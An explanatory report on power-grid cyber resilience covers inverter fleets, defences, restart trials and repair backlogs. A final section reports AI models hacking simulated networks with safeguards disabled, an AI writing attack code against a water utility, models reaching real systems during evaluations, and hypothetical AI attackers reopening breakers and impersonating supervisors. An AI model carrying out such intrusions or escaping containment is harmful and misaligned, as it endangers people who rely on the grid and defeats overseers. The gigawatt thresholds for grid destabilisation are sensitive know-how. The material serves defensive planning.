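The main lesson of the FSB attribution for a wind farm owner is that spying can be preparation for sabotage. CERT Polska knew of no earlier public report of Static Tundra destroying anything.

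### Solar inverters and the companies that control them

In Poland the attackers had to get into each farm's network, but the manufacturers of many solar inverters already have access to them. The owner's phone app usually works through the manufacturer's cloud service, which may also install updates and change settings. An intruder in that service, or a government able to give the company orders, could reach the inverters in a great many homes without breaking into any home's network.

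Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Sungrow, supplied more than half of the inverters shipped worldwide in 2024, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. In a 2025 study for the trade association SolarPower Europe, the engineering consultancy DNV found that more than a dozen Western and non-Western manufacturers each controlled well over 3 gigawatts of European inverter capacity. DNV judged that an attacker who compromised 3 gigawatts could cause serious problems for the grid. Three gigawatts is the combined output of 600,000 homes exporting 5 kilowatts each.

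In 2025 the security firm Forescout reported 46 new vulnerabilities in products from Sungrow, Growatt and the German manufacturer SMA, some of which could have let an attacker take over devices or their cloud accounts. Forescout estimated that an attacker would need to control about 4.5 gigawatts, less than 2% of Europe's solar capacity, to push the continent's grid frequency down to 49 hertz, where automatic load shedding begins.

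Some evidence also suggests that manufacturers can switch inverters off remotely. Reuters reported in May 2025 that someone in China had disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024, which led to a commercial dispute between two suppliers. Reuters could not establish how many inverters had stopped working. The same article cited unnamed sources who said that experts had found undocumented communication devices inside some Chinese inverters. Such devices do not show that anyone planned an attack.

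The estimates of 3 and 4.5 gigawatts are rough guides because the danger also depends on where the generation is lost and what else is happening on the grid. Spain lost only about 2 gigawatts in the seconds before its 2025 blackout. Europe's reserve was larger than that, but it could not fix high voltage.

Batteries can cause a larger swing than solar panels of the same rating because they can switch from supplying power to drawing it. In 2025, Puerto Rico's pooled batteries could in theory deliver 500 megawatts. If a false command made them all charge at the same rate instead, the grid would lose 500 megawatts of supply and gain 500 megawatts of demand. This 1,000-megawatt swing is larger than the generation shortfall the pool was meant to reduce. The IEA recommends rigorous protection for the platforms that coordinate such devices, and notes that distributed equipment has often spread faster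 than the measures to secure it.

Splitting the grid into islands does not stop this kind of attack, because the commands travel over the internet, not the power lines. An island may also cope less well than the full European grid, where losing 10 megawatts would have little effect. The invented city described earlier had 40 megawatts of engines, including 8 kept as a spare. Suppose it comes to rely on 10 megawatts of rooftop solar from a single manufacturer. If all those inverters stop at midday, the spare engine cannot cover the loss and relays have to shed load within seconds.

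### Defences and what they cost

Changing default passwords is the cheapest defence and the one most clearly supported by the evidence from Poland. If a technician needs a day per site, including travel, 30 farms take six working weeks. The US alert, reproduced by Manufacturing Business Technology, tells operators to change default passwords immediately and to require suppliers to do the same in future. Requiring a second proof of identity for remote access would also have made a stolen password much less useful. But a maintenance firm that gives every site its own password has to keep the list somewhere, and that list becomes a new shared weakness.

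Separating networks is also fairly cheap if designers plan for it. Polish distribution companies already required wind and solar farms to communicate with them through a simple serial link, which makes it harder for an intruder at a farm to reach the distribution company's network. The wind farm used in the attack on the second cogeneration plant met this requirement, but the rule did not cover the router's administration page, which the attackers used to get onto the mobile network.

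CERT Polska recommends blocking contact between devices on such networks unless they need it, and treating the networks as no more trustworthy than the internet. Blocking contact mostly means changing settings. Finding out which connections are necessary takes longer, and monitoring the remaining traffic costs money every year.

Those yearly costs weigh more heavily on small sites. Suppose good monitoring costs €20,000 a year per site:

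| How 1,200 megawatts is divided | Sites | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| One large power station | 1 | €20,000 |
| Wind or solar farms of 40 megawatts | 30 | €600,000 |
| Gas engines of 2.2 megawatts | 545 | €10.9 million |

The price is invented, and owners could reduce the real cost by sharing a monitoring service. But that service would need some access to every site, so it would have to be very well protected itself. Monitoring each home solar system isn't feasible, so manufacturers and grid companies have to do most of the work there.

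Local manual control limits the damage when these defences fail. The second cogeneration plant recovered quickly because it had staff on site and backups of its controller software. Wind and solar substations are usually unstaffed. Five crews spending three hours per visit would need 18 hours to reach all 30 farms, and they would also need replacements for the devices they could not repair. A grid company can spend less by keeping crews and spares only for the sites it cannot do without for a day.

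Mixing suppliers protects against a flaw in one manufacturer's code. It does little about bad habits that all the installers share, as the two makes of controller in Poland showed. Nor did variety stop the attackers who struck Ukraine in 2015, who dealt with three different control systems. Mixed equipment also requires more kinds of spare parts and more training, and it takes longer to repair than standard equipment. Variety is probably most worthwhile among devices that could cause a blackout if they all failed together, such as the inverters that set an island's voltage.

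Limiting how quickly inverters respond to remote commands could make a hijacked fleet less dangerous. If a false command shuts down 3 gigawatts of inverters at once, the loss uses up the grid's entire fast reserve. If each inverter instead reduces its output gradually over ten minutes, the loss grows by 5 megawatts a second, and operators have time to start other plants. The inverters would also respond more slowly to genuine commands when there is too much power. Automatic responses to local frequency can stay fast because they do not depend on an outside message.

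A limit on how fast a site can change its output works only if the attacker cannot remove it. In Poland the attackers replaced the firmware on many controllers, which would have erased any limit built into it. Some of the controllers could check whether an update was genuine, but nobody had turned the check on, and a flaw would have let an attacker bypass it anyway. A separate physical device that enforces the limit would be safer, but it would be another piece of equipment to buy and maintain.

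Governments have begun to regulate remote access as well as equipment. Lithuania passed a law in 2024 that bars Chinese manufacturers from remotely controlling solar, wind and battery installations larger than 100 kilowatts. It took effect for new installations in May 2025. The law deals with one possible attacker, but a European company's cloud service can have flaws too. It also doesn't cover 5-kilowatt home systems, although ten thousand of them together have more capacity than one of the Polish farms.

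The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers small devices too. It requires manufacturers to sell connected products with secure default settings and to fix vulnerabilities during a support period. Most of the Act's obligations are due to apply from December 2027, but they generally will not cover products already on the market by then unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them. Inverters often last more than ten years, so many installed before the rules apply will still be running in the late 2030s.

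## Restoring a fragmented grid

Vulnerable inverters and controllers will stay in service for years, so grid companies also have to plan for attacks that succeed. After a total blackout, operators have to rebuild the grid gradually from a few generators and join any islands it has broken into. Where the attack has wrecked equipment, crews must repair or replace it first.

### A restart, step by step

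Britain has tested grid restoration with small generators. NESO's *Closedown Report* (2023) describes Distributed ReStart, an £11.7 million project that built temporary islands at three sites in Scotland. In each trial, one "anchor" generator set the voltage and frequency for the rest of the island.

| Site | Anchor generator | Highest voltage reached | Other sources in the island |
|---|---|---|---|
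| Galloway, 2020–22 | Hydro, 13 or 15 MVA | 275 kV | Turbines at two wind farms |
| Chapelcross, 2022 | Biomass, 45 MW | 400 kV | None |
| Redhouse, 2023 | Battery, 8 MW | 132 kV | Solar farm, diesel generator |

The anchor generator has to start without outside power. In *Grid planners put ‘black start’ technology to the test*, Sobczak (2018) quotes an engineer who says any generator bigger than 30 or 40 megawatts needs a smaller one to get it going. The Chapelcross biomass plant uses about 5 megawatts for its own equipment. The project hired diesel generators that could keep this equipment running, but restarting its largest motors would have taken about twice as much diesel capacity. The trial therefore left out the black start and tested what the plant could do once it was running.

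The next step is to energise a line and the transformers along it. A transformer draws a brief surge of distorted current when it first receives voltage. A full grid absorbs this easily, but in a small island the surge can push the voltage high enough to trip the only generator. NESO's *Demonstration of Black Start from DERs (Live Trials Report) Part 2* (2022) reports that energising a 24-MVA transformer from the Galloway island distorted the voltage for more than half a second, while energising the same transformer from the main grid had a barely visible effect.

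Engineers reduced the surge by lowering the generator's voltage to 75% or 85% of normal before closing the switch, or by connecting some load first to damp the disturbance. They also used a relay that closes the switch at the best moment in the alternating-current cycle, which cut the surge to about a tenth of the worst case.

Operators then add customers in blocks small enough for the generator to handle. The 13-MVA hydro generator at Kendoon, in Galloway, could take only about 1 megawatt at a time. One such step lowered the frequency from 49.8 hertz to 47.45, just below the permitted limit of 47.5. The frequency fell for nine seconds because the water feeding a turbine is slow to speed up. At Chapelcross, where steam drives the turbine, a step of 4.5 megawatts lowered the frequency by only 0.4 hertz. The Redhouse battery easily handled 4 megawatts, the largest step the test equipment could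 apply, according to NESO's *Demonstration of Black Start from DERs (Live Trials Report) Part 3* (2023).

The size of these blocks matters because operators switch whole lines rather than single houses. If the smallest line they can switch carries 2 megawatts, the Kendoon generator cannot supply it alone, however long they wait. Adding generation also disturbs a small island. Each wind turbine that started in Galloway supplied only 0.3 megawatts, but it pushed the frequency up to about 51 hertz.

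Operators join an island to another grid much as a microgrid reconnects, by closing the switch when the cycles on the two sides line up. If the frequencies differ by $\Delta f$ hertz, the angle $\theta$ between the cycles changes at

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = 360\,\Delta f \text{ degrees per second}$$

At Redhouse, the switch closed with a frequency difference of 0.06 hertz and a phase angle of 7.5 degrees. The angle was therefore changing by about 22 degrees a second. If operators accept up to 10 degrees either way, they have 0.9 seconds to close the switch before they must wait for the cycles to line up again. With a difference of 0.5 hertz, they would have only 0.1 seconds. An automatic controller matched the two sides at Redhouse, and joining them took about two minutes.

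### What went wrong in the trials

The first attempt at Chapelcross failed because engineers put the plant into island mode while it was still connected to the main grid, which was running at 49.91 hertz. The plant's controls kept raising its output to bring the frequency to 50 hertz, which one plant could not do for the whole of Britain. The plant tripped after 101 seconds, and testing stopped for the day.

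The next afternoon, the engineers energised the first cable at 16:35 and the largest transformer at 17:48. Relays immediately disconnected the transformer, apparently because a wrong setting left out a planned quarter-second delay. The engineers corrected the setting, re-energised the line and successfully energised the transformer at 18:29. The disconnection delayed the work by 41 minutes, even though specialists were standing by and the grid was not under attack.

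At Redhouse, the battery and diesel generator together became unstable and tripped while energising a large transformer and a 132-kilovolt line. They later succeeded with a relay that times the switching. NESO argues that engineers should test unusual restart sequences on the real network as far as practical, because computer models often lack equipment data and may not predict which relays will trip.

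The trials are good evidence that small generators can energise a large network, but much weaker evidence that they can supply a town, because the islands fed adjustable test loads rather than real customers. The islands at Chapelcross and Redhouse were also joined to the healthy main grid, whose frequency is fairly steady. The frequencies of two weak islands would both drift, which would make them harder to keep matched.

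From 2026, Britain's new restoration standard requires 60% of demand to be restored within 24 hours of a total shutdown. National Grid ESO (now NESO) hoped that restarts from small generators could cut restoration time from 5–7 days to between a few hours and three days. Three trials cannot confirm that a wide rollout would achieve this.

### When more islands save time

Starting in several places at once lets crews work in parallel, but each extra island also needs joining to the rest. Suppose a grid would take $W$ hours to restore from one starting point. If $n$ islands share the work equally, and one team then joins them one at a time, taking $j$ hours for each join, the total is

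$$T = \frac{W}{n} + (n-1)\,j$$

With $W = 24$ hours and $j = 0.5$ hours, a restart takes 24 hours from one island and 7.5 hours from four. Seven islands give the fastest restart, at 6.4 hours, while 24 islands take 12.5 hours. If poor communications raise the time per join to two hours, the fastest restart takes 12 hours, with three or four islands.

Customers can get power back before operators reconnect all the islands. With 24 islands, each could finish its own restoration in an hour if it had enough generation. More islands can therefore reduce unserved energy even while they delay the return of a single grid. This does not work when generation is in the wrong places, because an island with a surplus cannot supply one with a shortage until operators connect them.

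Small islands also limit which generators can connect. Most wind turbines and solar panels use inverters that need a strong voltage to follow. NESO's *Final Findings and Proposals for Electricity System Restoration from DERs* (2023) says that these inverters typically become unstable when the network's fault level, the power that would flow into a short circuit, is less than about three times their rating. An island with a fault level of 60 MVA could therefore support roughly 20 MVA of inverters. The Galloway test area has about 100 megawatts of wind power, so most of it might have to stay disconnected until the island had grown. Weak short-circuit currents also make faults harder for relays to detect.

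The Chapelcross plant's controls, which tripped it on the first day, work well when it is the only generator regulating the frequency. NESO warns that two generators with such controls could interfere with each other after their islands merge. Someone has to decide which generator will lead frequency regulation and change the settings on the other.

NESO recommends at least two control engineers for each local restoration plan, so seven islands would need at least 14 engineers and 24 islands at least 48. It designed an automatic controller partly to reduce their workload. When engineers deliberately tripped the diesel generator at Redhouse, the controller rebalanced the island in 0.86 seconds by changing the test load. But the controller needs a communications network with its own backup power and protection against intruders, and British distribution companies would have to upgrade theirs.

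Fragmentation speeds up a restart when the whole grid is dead and many of its parts have generators that can start without outside power. Several more starting points might have saved Portugal hours in 2025, when it depended on two black-start stations. When the main grid is healthy, as in Ukraine in 2015, islands mostly add work. Crews there could close breakers onto dead lines. If the towns had been running as islands, crews would have had to synchronise each one with the main grid, or switch it off briefly and reconnect it. However, customers in those towns would have had power in the meantime.

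### Restarting with the attacker still inside

DARPA, the US military's research agency, studied what happens when operators, unlike the Scottish engineers, cannot trust their instruments. Its RADICS programme, which ran from 2016 to 2020, developed tools for restarting a grid during a cyberattack, with the goal of restoring service within seven days, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Perspecta Labs assists DARPA with simulated cyberattack on Plum Island*.

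DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) warns that an attacker might make a dead substation appear to have power, so that nobody goes to restore it. The researchers therefore built sensors that measure electricity directly instead of relying on the grid's own data. They also built separate emergency communications and tools for finding malicious software.

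They tested these in seven exercises. The early exercises were in laboratories and the later ones on Plum Island, off Long Island, where DARPA had built small working substations on live power lines. More than 100 people took part in the fourth, in November 2018. In the scenario, power had been out for a month and backup batteries had run out. Grid operators had to restart two fictional utilities from diesel generators and keep one critical building powered while a team of hackers attacked them.

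Defense One's *Pentagon Researchers Test 'Worst-Case Scenario' Attack on US Power Grid* (2018) describes a test involving two utilities. One utility initially distrusted its computers and sent workers to operate switches by hand. By the sixth day both utilities were supplying the building, but then an attack knocked one of them out. The operators had to bring power to the building from the surviving utility, one substation at a time, and succeeded by the end of the seventh day.

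That success is weak evidence of how teams would fare in a real attack, because the organisers adjusted the difficulty so that the teams would only just manage. The delays are more informative. The researchers spent a whole day investigating a suspected attack that turned out to be an ordinary quirk of the grid. Rain grounded a balloon meant to detect which lines were live. The tools often needed their developers on site, and the developers had to wait an hour or two for a ferry. Defense One notes that the wait could be days in a real blackout, with a few experts travelling between sites.

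A fragmented grid would worsen the shortage of experts, since each island needs someone to determine which equipment is safe to use. If one expert team takes half a day per substation, it would need 25 days to check 50 substations. Five teams could finish in five days if they lost no time to false alarms.

By the final exercise, in October 2020, utility and National Guard volunteers were operating the tools themselves, and three separate utilities had to work out how to supply each other. The exercise still took place on a purpose-built network. According to T&D World's *Situational Awareness for Black Start Recovery*, no one has ever attempted a real restart across several utilities without power, phones or internet.

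When the programme ended, grid devices still had no standard way for investigators to extract evidence of what an attacker had done to them. DARPA says that if operators lose their control software, engineers can spend weeks building models of tens of thousands of points on the grid by hand. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a prototype that could model a grid in seconds or minutes on a laptop. This speed would be especially useful for a fragmented grid, because each new combination of surviving lines needs a new calculation.

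### Transformers, spares and crews

Switching cannot replace a burnt-out transformer. Manufacturers build most large transformers to order, and in mid-2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average US wait at 128 weeks, or 144 weeks for those that connect power stations to the grid.

Smaller equipment can arrive much sooner. The IEA reports that DTEK finished its six battery sites in Ukraine in six months, although planning had begun years earlier. Cogeneration units take more time after delivery because installing them requires engineers, a gas supply and a grid connection.

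A spare transformer cuts the wait for a replacement from years to the time it takes to move and install the spare. Ukraine has created a national reserve, and the IEA suggests keeping such equipment underground or in a neighbouring country. The reserve is hard to maintain because Ukraine's grid uses many Soviet-era designs, the world supply of parts is shrinking, and Russian strikes keep destroying them.

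Repairs also need crews who can reach the site. Ukrainian companies benefited from having their own engineers rather than contractors, and from training people for several roles. But Russia has increasingly struck the same site twice in quick succession, which endangers the crews sent to repair it. DIXI Group adds that air-raid alerts and restricted access also slow the work.

### When damage outruns repair

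Let $B$ be the capacity out of service, $D$ the new damage each week and $R$ the capacity crews can repair each week. After one more week, the backlog is

$$B_{\text{next}} = \max(0,\; B + D - R)$$

If $D$ stays above $R$, the backlog grows until there is nothing left to damage. Compare two fleets of 3,000 megawatts, one with ten large units and the other with 1,500 small ones. Each has eight repair crews. The numbers are invented:

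| | Ten units of 300 MW | 1,500 units of 2 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Hits needed to disable a unit | 20 | 1 |
| Capacity lost per hit, on average | 15 MW | 2 MW |
| Work to repair a unit | 24 crew-weeks | 1 crew-week |
| Capacity eight crews repair per week | 100 MW | 16 MW |
| Hits per week before the backlog grows | 6.7 | 8 |
| Backlog after 20 weeks at 10 hits a week | 1,000 MW | 80 MW |

The repair backlog starts to grow at nearly the same rate of attack in both fleets, because each hit creates about as much repair work. The advantage of small units is that each week of delayed work keeps much less power offline. In this example, ten hits a week would remove a third of the large-unit fleet over the winter and less than 3% of the small-unit fleet.

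A heavier attack would still seriously damage the small units. Russia's drone launches in 2025 averaged about 960 a week. If 5% got through and each disabled one unit, the small fleet would lose 96 megawatts a week and recover 16. After 20 weeks it would be missing 1,600 megawatts, more than half its capacity. The same attack would disable the whole large fleet in five weeks. To damage the small fleet this much, Russia would have to find every small site and aim its drones at little else, so these figures exaggerate the danger.

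The comparison changes if each small unit takes three crew-weeks to repair because the units differ and parts are hard to find. The backlog then grows once attacks exceed 2.7 hits a week, instead of eight. At ten hits a week, it reaches about 290 megawatts after 20 weeks. In the large fleet, if each loss also destroys a transformer and there are no spares, no unit returns that winter and all ten are out by week 20.

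Reducing the damage can help as much as adding crews. The IEA reports that in tests, sandbags, concrete barriers and similar protection cut damage from indirect hits by about half. If most of the ten weekly hits are indirect, halving their damage keeps both backlogs from growing. But barriers are easier to put around ten sites than 1,500, and they do much less against a direct hit.

Dispersing generation can therefore greatly reduce how much power is lost in an attack but still leave crews with more repairs to make. If an attack lasts one night, the extra repairs matter little, because most customers still have power. Under repeated strikes, the repair backlog can become a serious weakness, particularly if the small units are of many different makes.

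### Standard parts or varied ones

Grids are quicker to repair when replacement equipment matches what was there before. Lithuania gave Ukraine two 200-MVA transformers that engineers could install immediately, because both countries' grids used the same Soviet voltage levels. Lithuania could spare them because it had replaced them while preparing to join the European grid. Many other donated transformers, switches and relays needed extra engineering work to fit. DIXI Group says that standard parts and temporary supply kits can cut restoration from weeks to days, and have affected its speed more than the amount of funding has.

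According to the IEA, Austria's transmission operator reduced its large transformers to four designs before it had an emergency, so that one spare can serve several substations. A utility needs one spare of each design to be sure of replacing any single transformer, so one that cuts its designs from 12 to four needs eight fewer spares. The Austrian operator also signed several supply contracts, because parts such as voltage regulators can run short.

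But identical devices can also fail together, as the previous section described for inverters and controllers. This matters less for the main body of a transformer, which is copper, steel and insulation. Identical transformers could share a manufacturing defect, but their main bodies contain no software for a hacker to exploit. The relays and controllers around them do contain software, so it makes sense to standardise the heavy equipment first and be more cautious about the electronics.

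One possible compromise for the electronics is to run different software on identical hardware. Suppose a company has 30 controllers and wants to be able to replace any three that fail. With identical hardware, three spares are enough, because technicians can load whichever software the site needs. With three makes of hardware, the company would need three spares of each, or nine. Running three independent programs on ten controllers each would give similar protection against a flaw in one program, without the extra spares.

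The Scottish project offers a partial model. It commissioned four manufacturers to design its restoration controller and used their designs to write a common specification of what such a controller must do. Distribution companies can then buy different products that do the same job.

This compromise reduces the risk but does not remove it. A flaw in the shared hardware could still expose all 30 controllers. Operators can also run different programs together only if they all accept the same standard commands. The software used against Kyiv in 2016 sent commands in the grid's own protocols, and either program would open a breaker in response to such a command. Default passwords can also defeat variety, as they did in Poland.

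Variety may be hardest to preserve during a restart. A crew with one working configuration and 30 dead sites has good reason to copy it to all of them, which would give the attacker a single target again. The company can prepare by keeping tested copies of each version offline and deciding in advance which sites get which. It then has to update and rehearse all three versions every year. That is probably worth the expense for the controllers that keep an island stable, but not for every meter and sensor.

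## What changes when the attacker is an AI

Human attackers have needed more people and time for each extra site. In Poland, for example, they spent about a week exploring one heating plant before they stopped its turbine. Dispersing generation protects a grid partly because an attacker who needs a team for a week at each site doesn't have the people or time to attack hundreds.

An AI could make each site much cheaper to attack. Copies of one model could replace skilled staff, each studying a different site and adjusting its attack while crews make repairs. But an AI can't reach a switch that has no network connection, and it needs people or machines to blow up a transformer. How well a dispersed grid holds up against an AI therefore depends on how much of its protection came from the expense of hacking.

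### How well current models break into networks

On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. AISI found that the two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, without human help in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Despite its name, Zero Energy imitates a research company's office network and has nothing to do with electricity.

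GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. It took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, took 42.6 hours and $429. AISI built the network with a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Nobody planted a weakness for the models to find. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier test networks.

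The test conditions made the task easier in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching for intruders, and that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no passwords. The models had no internet access, and the network was smaller than most companies'. Although the models succeeded in all twelve attempts, their true failure rate on this one network could still be as high as about 22%. However, AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling".

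The safeguards matter if the attacker is a person using a public AI service. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass the cyber restrictions, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The safeguards matter much less if someone steals a model or runs an openly available one, or if the AI itself is hostile and acts without being asked.

There is far less evidence about industrial control systems. AISI's test for these systems, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck in the office-network part, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack machinery. A later version completed the test in three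 of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI says its test networks of that generation were small and undefended, and that the model started inside them.

With three successes in ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The successes do show that a model can carry out a simple industrial attack from start to finish. A real substation has more equipment, people who may notice something odd, and relays that work independently of the control software.

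Results on real software and hardware are more mixed. Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14% and 17% in each of the first three categories.

All these results will soon be out of date. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the next two models it tested exceeded that trend. At that rate, task length would roughly double in the five months AISI spent building Zero Energy, and grow almost sixfold in a year. The inverters and controllers that grid companies buy now will face much stronger attackers before they wear out.

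### From an office network to a damaged machine

The best-documented use of AI against a utility is an attack on the water company serving Monterrey, Mexico. An unknown attacker got into its office network in January 2026 and used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that Claude wrote a 17,000-line attack program and kept revising it based on what worked. Dragos estimates that the AI tools cut days or weeks of programming to hours.

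The attacker had shown no interest in the water company's machinery until Claude found a server that linked it to the office network. Claude had not been briefed on industrial systems, but it recognised what the server was for and rated it an important target. It then read the manufacturer's documentation and tried a long list of passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the control system.

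The AI identified where to look, and an ordinary defence, a decent password, stopped the attack. Dragos says it hasn't seen AI systems disrupt infrastructure on their own in real attacks, and that current models provide no new methods specific to industrial equipment. That assessment is based on attacks that used models from early 2026 or before, which are well behind the two that solved Zero Energy.

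Causing lasting damage takes engineering knowledge as well as access. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) compares two attacks on Israeli targets. At a food plant, an intruder who understood refrigeration changed valve settings and destroyed the compressors. Engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system, partly because the replacements did not match the originals. A program meant to sabotage water plants deleted itself because of a coding error, and the part that would have moved equipment was unfinished.

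Coding errors also kept the tool for disabling relays from working in the 2016 attack on Kyiv. An AI that programs well would probably make fewer such errors, and it could explain unfamiliar equipment to an attacker. The need for human expertise is therefore a weaker barrier than it was, although it is hard to say how much weaker.

Testing is a bigger obstacle. A model breaking into a network usually gets immediate feedback on whether a step worked, and can try something else if it didn't. To wreck a transformer, it has to predict how the transformer, its relays and the surrounding grid will behave together, and a failed attempt may alert the operators. Some governments have laboratories with the right equipment and can practise first. Copies of an AI on rented servers would need someone to give them access to such a laboratory, or a very good simulation.

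The AI-driven attacks seen in Britain so far fit this pattern of speed without much novelty. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has observed the rise since September 2026 and that none of the weaknesses involved were new. *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the agency expects AI cyberattacks on the country's critical infrastructure by 2028, mostly through existing methods on a larger scale. Small generators are still at risk, because the existing methods include using default passwords, which was enough at 30 Polish farms.

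Most of this evidence concerns people directing AI tools, and there is much less evidence about AI systems attacking on their own initiative. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from four companies reached real-world systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. People had told the models to hack something, so the incidents point more to poor containment than to hostile intent.

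### What cheap copies do to the protection from dispersal

The earlier comparison of monitoring costs used 1,200 megawatts of gas engines spread over 545 sites. If a human team needed a week to attack each site, one team would take more than ten years and ten teams would take about a year. If an AI could attack each site for the $168 that GPT-6.2 Astra needed for Zero Energy, attacking all 545 would cost about $92,000, and copies of the AI could work on them at the same time.

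That price comes from a different kind of network and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Even at 100 times the price, the total would be only $9.2 million, well within a government's budget. The cost of hacking many separate sites won't protect a dispersed grid for much longer, at least where the sites are online and unmonitored.

Using several makes of controller also delays an AI attacker less. The attackers in 2015 took months to learn three control systems. In Monterrey, Claude researched an unfamiliar product within a single intrusion. A mix of makes still prevents one flaw from disabling everything, but each make no longer adds months of study.

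Dispersal keeps one advantage, because more sites give the defenders more chances to notice. Suppose each intrusion has a 1% chance of raising an alarm before the attack begins. If the alarms are independent, the chance that an attacker gets into $n$ sites unnoticed is

$$P = (1 - 0.01)^n$$

The chance of raising no alarm is 74% for 30 sites but only 0.4% for 545. An attacker could lower the 1% chance of an alarm at each site by striking sooner after breaking in, but would then have less time to learn each site. Extra sites only help if their owners check alarms and pass warnings on quickly. If nobody monitors the small sites, the chance of an alarm at each is close to zero, and extra sites add almost nothing to the chance of detection.

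Copies of one AI may also share weaknesses. If one copy can't work out how a controller behaves, the next may fail in the same way, so 545 copies are not as good as 545 different experts. In the AISI runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took just over five hours and its median run took three times as long, which gives some idea of how much luck matters.

Some sites use equipment once considered old-fashioned that an AI cannot attack remotely, however much effort it spends. A diesel generator with a mechanical governor and no modem has nothing to hack, and a breaker that closes only by hand stays open until a person closes it.

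### One attack on many sites at once

The three cases below use the same invented region. It has 1,000 megawatts of demand, supplied through 100 equal substations, and 25 repair crews that need three hours per visit. Local generators can serve 100 megawatts of critical load, spread evenly, if they can run as islands.

In the first case, an AI opens the breakers at all 100 substations at the same moment and does nothing else. The equipment is undamaged, and the larger grid outside the region is working normally. The crews close the breakers by hand in four rounds, so the last customers get power back after 12 hours and the average customer after 7.5. The region loses 7.5 load-hours.

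Islands would reduce that to 6.75 load-hours. The number of crews matters much more, because with five crews instead of 25 the last substation comes back after 60 hours and the loss is 31.5 load-hours. But for a hospital, a working island prevents an outage of up to 12 hours, or 60 with five crews, which is longer than most batteries last.

An AI makes this case worse mainly by attacking a wider area at once. Neighbouring utilities can send crews when a storm hits one region, but if an AI opens breakers across a whole country on the same afternoon, every utility needs its own crews. The larger grid may also collapse if it loses too much load or generation too suddenly, and crews would then have no power to send through the breakers they close. Islands would be much more valuable then, because operators could restart the grid from them.

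Remote control would fail first, then the backup batteries in substations and phone masts. Local generators would also fail at the start if the attacker had got into their controllers, so islands help only to the extent that their controls are separate from the grid's.

### An attack that continues during repairs

Now suppose the AI is still inside the control system while crews are working. In every three-hour round the crews close the breakers at 25 substations, but the AI reopens a fraction $r$ of those already restored. If $s$ substations have power after one round, the number after the next is

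$$s_{\text{next}} = \min\left(100,\; (1-r)\,s + 25\right)$$

If the AI reopens a tenth of them each round, the crews still finish in 15 hours. If it reopens half, the number of powered substations levels off at 50, because the crews then restore 25 each round and lose 25. After ten days the region has lost 123 load-hours, sixteen times as much as in the first case. The crews also have to sleep, and with half of them off duty at any time, only about 25 substations would have power.

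The crews can stop this by disconnecting remote control at each substation before they close its breakers. The AI then can't reopen them, and power returns to the region in 12 hours, as before. The Ukrainian companies did roughly this in 2015, and had to switch manually for months afterward. A utility has to be willing to choose this early, because if operators try to clean their systems while still using them, the region could stay half-restored for days.

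An AI attacker's persistence matters most. Human attackers get tired or run out of prepared tools. In Monterrey, the attacker's AI developed one set of tools from a basic version to a finished product within two days, during the intrusion. If defenders block one route, they should expect another attempt within hours. An AI might also give crews false instructions in a familiar voice, so crews need a way to confirm orders without relying on the phone network or recognising the speaker.

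Even a weak attacker can cause delays by making people suspicious. DARPA's researchers found that false alarms also take up time. If each check took half a day, five expert teams would need ten days to check all 100 substations.

Local generation is worth much more in this case, since the alternative for a hospital may be ten days of unreliable supply. The microgrid in the earlier endurance example could last 8.6 days in dark weather without a fuel delivery. Its operators should disconnect it from outside networks as soon as the attack starts and run it by hand. Manual operation will probably be less efficient, with more spare capacity and a simpler choice of which loads to serve. Trust in the instruments and the endurance of the crews would fail first, and fuel would become the limit in the second week.

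### A cyberattack with drones or sabotage

In the third case, the AI opens all the breakers and drones or saboteurs wreck ten of the substations. Crews restore the other 90 in 12 hours. If each wrecked substation takes ten days to repair and crews work on all ten at once, they add 24 load-hours, for a total of about 31. If spare transformers are unavailable and temporary connections take 60 days to build, the total is about 151. In both cases, most of the harm comes from the ten wrecked substations.

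Running more copies of an AI does little to make the physical part of an attack easier, because someone still has to make or buy drones and explosives, move them near the target and launch them. A hostile AI could hire or deceive people, or take over machines, as in the scenario Karnofsky describes, but no documented AI attack has come close to that. For now, a state with its own drones and an AI to do the hacking is a more plausible attacker of this kind than an AI acting alone.

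The cyberattack makes the physical damage worse by slowing the response. With the operators' screens down, nobody knows which ten substations are wrecked, and crews may spend their first visits finding out. A crew that drives two hours to a burnt transformer could have used that time to restore another district. Russian hackers may have had a similar aim in October 2022, when they tripped breakers during missile strikes.

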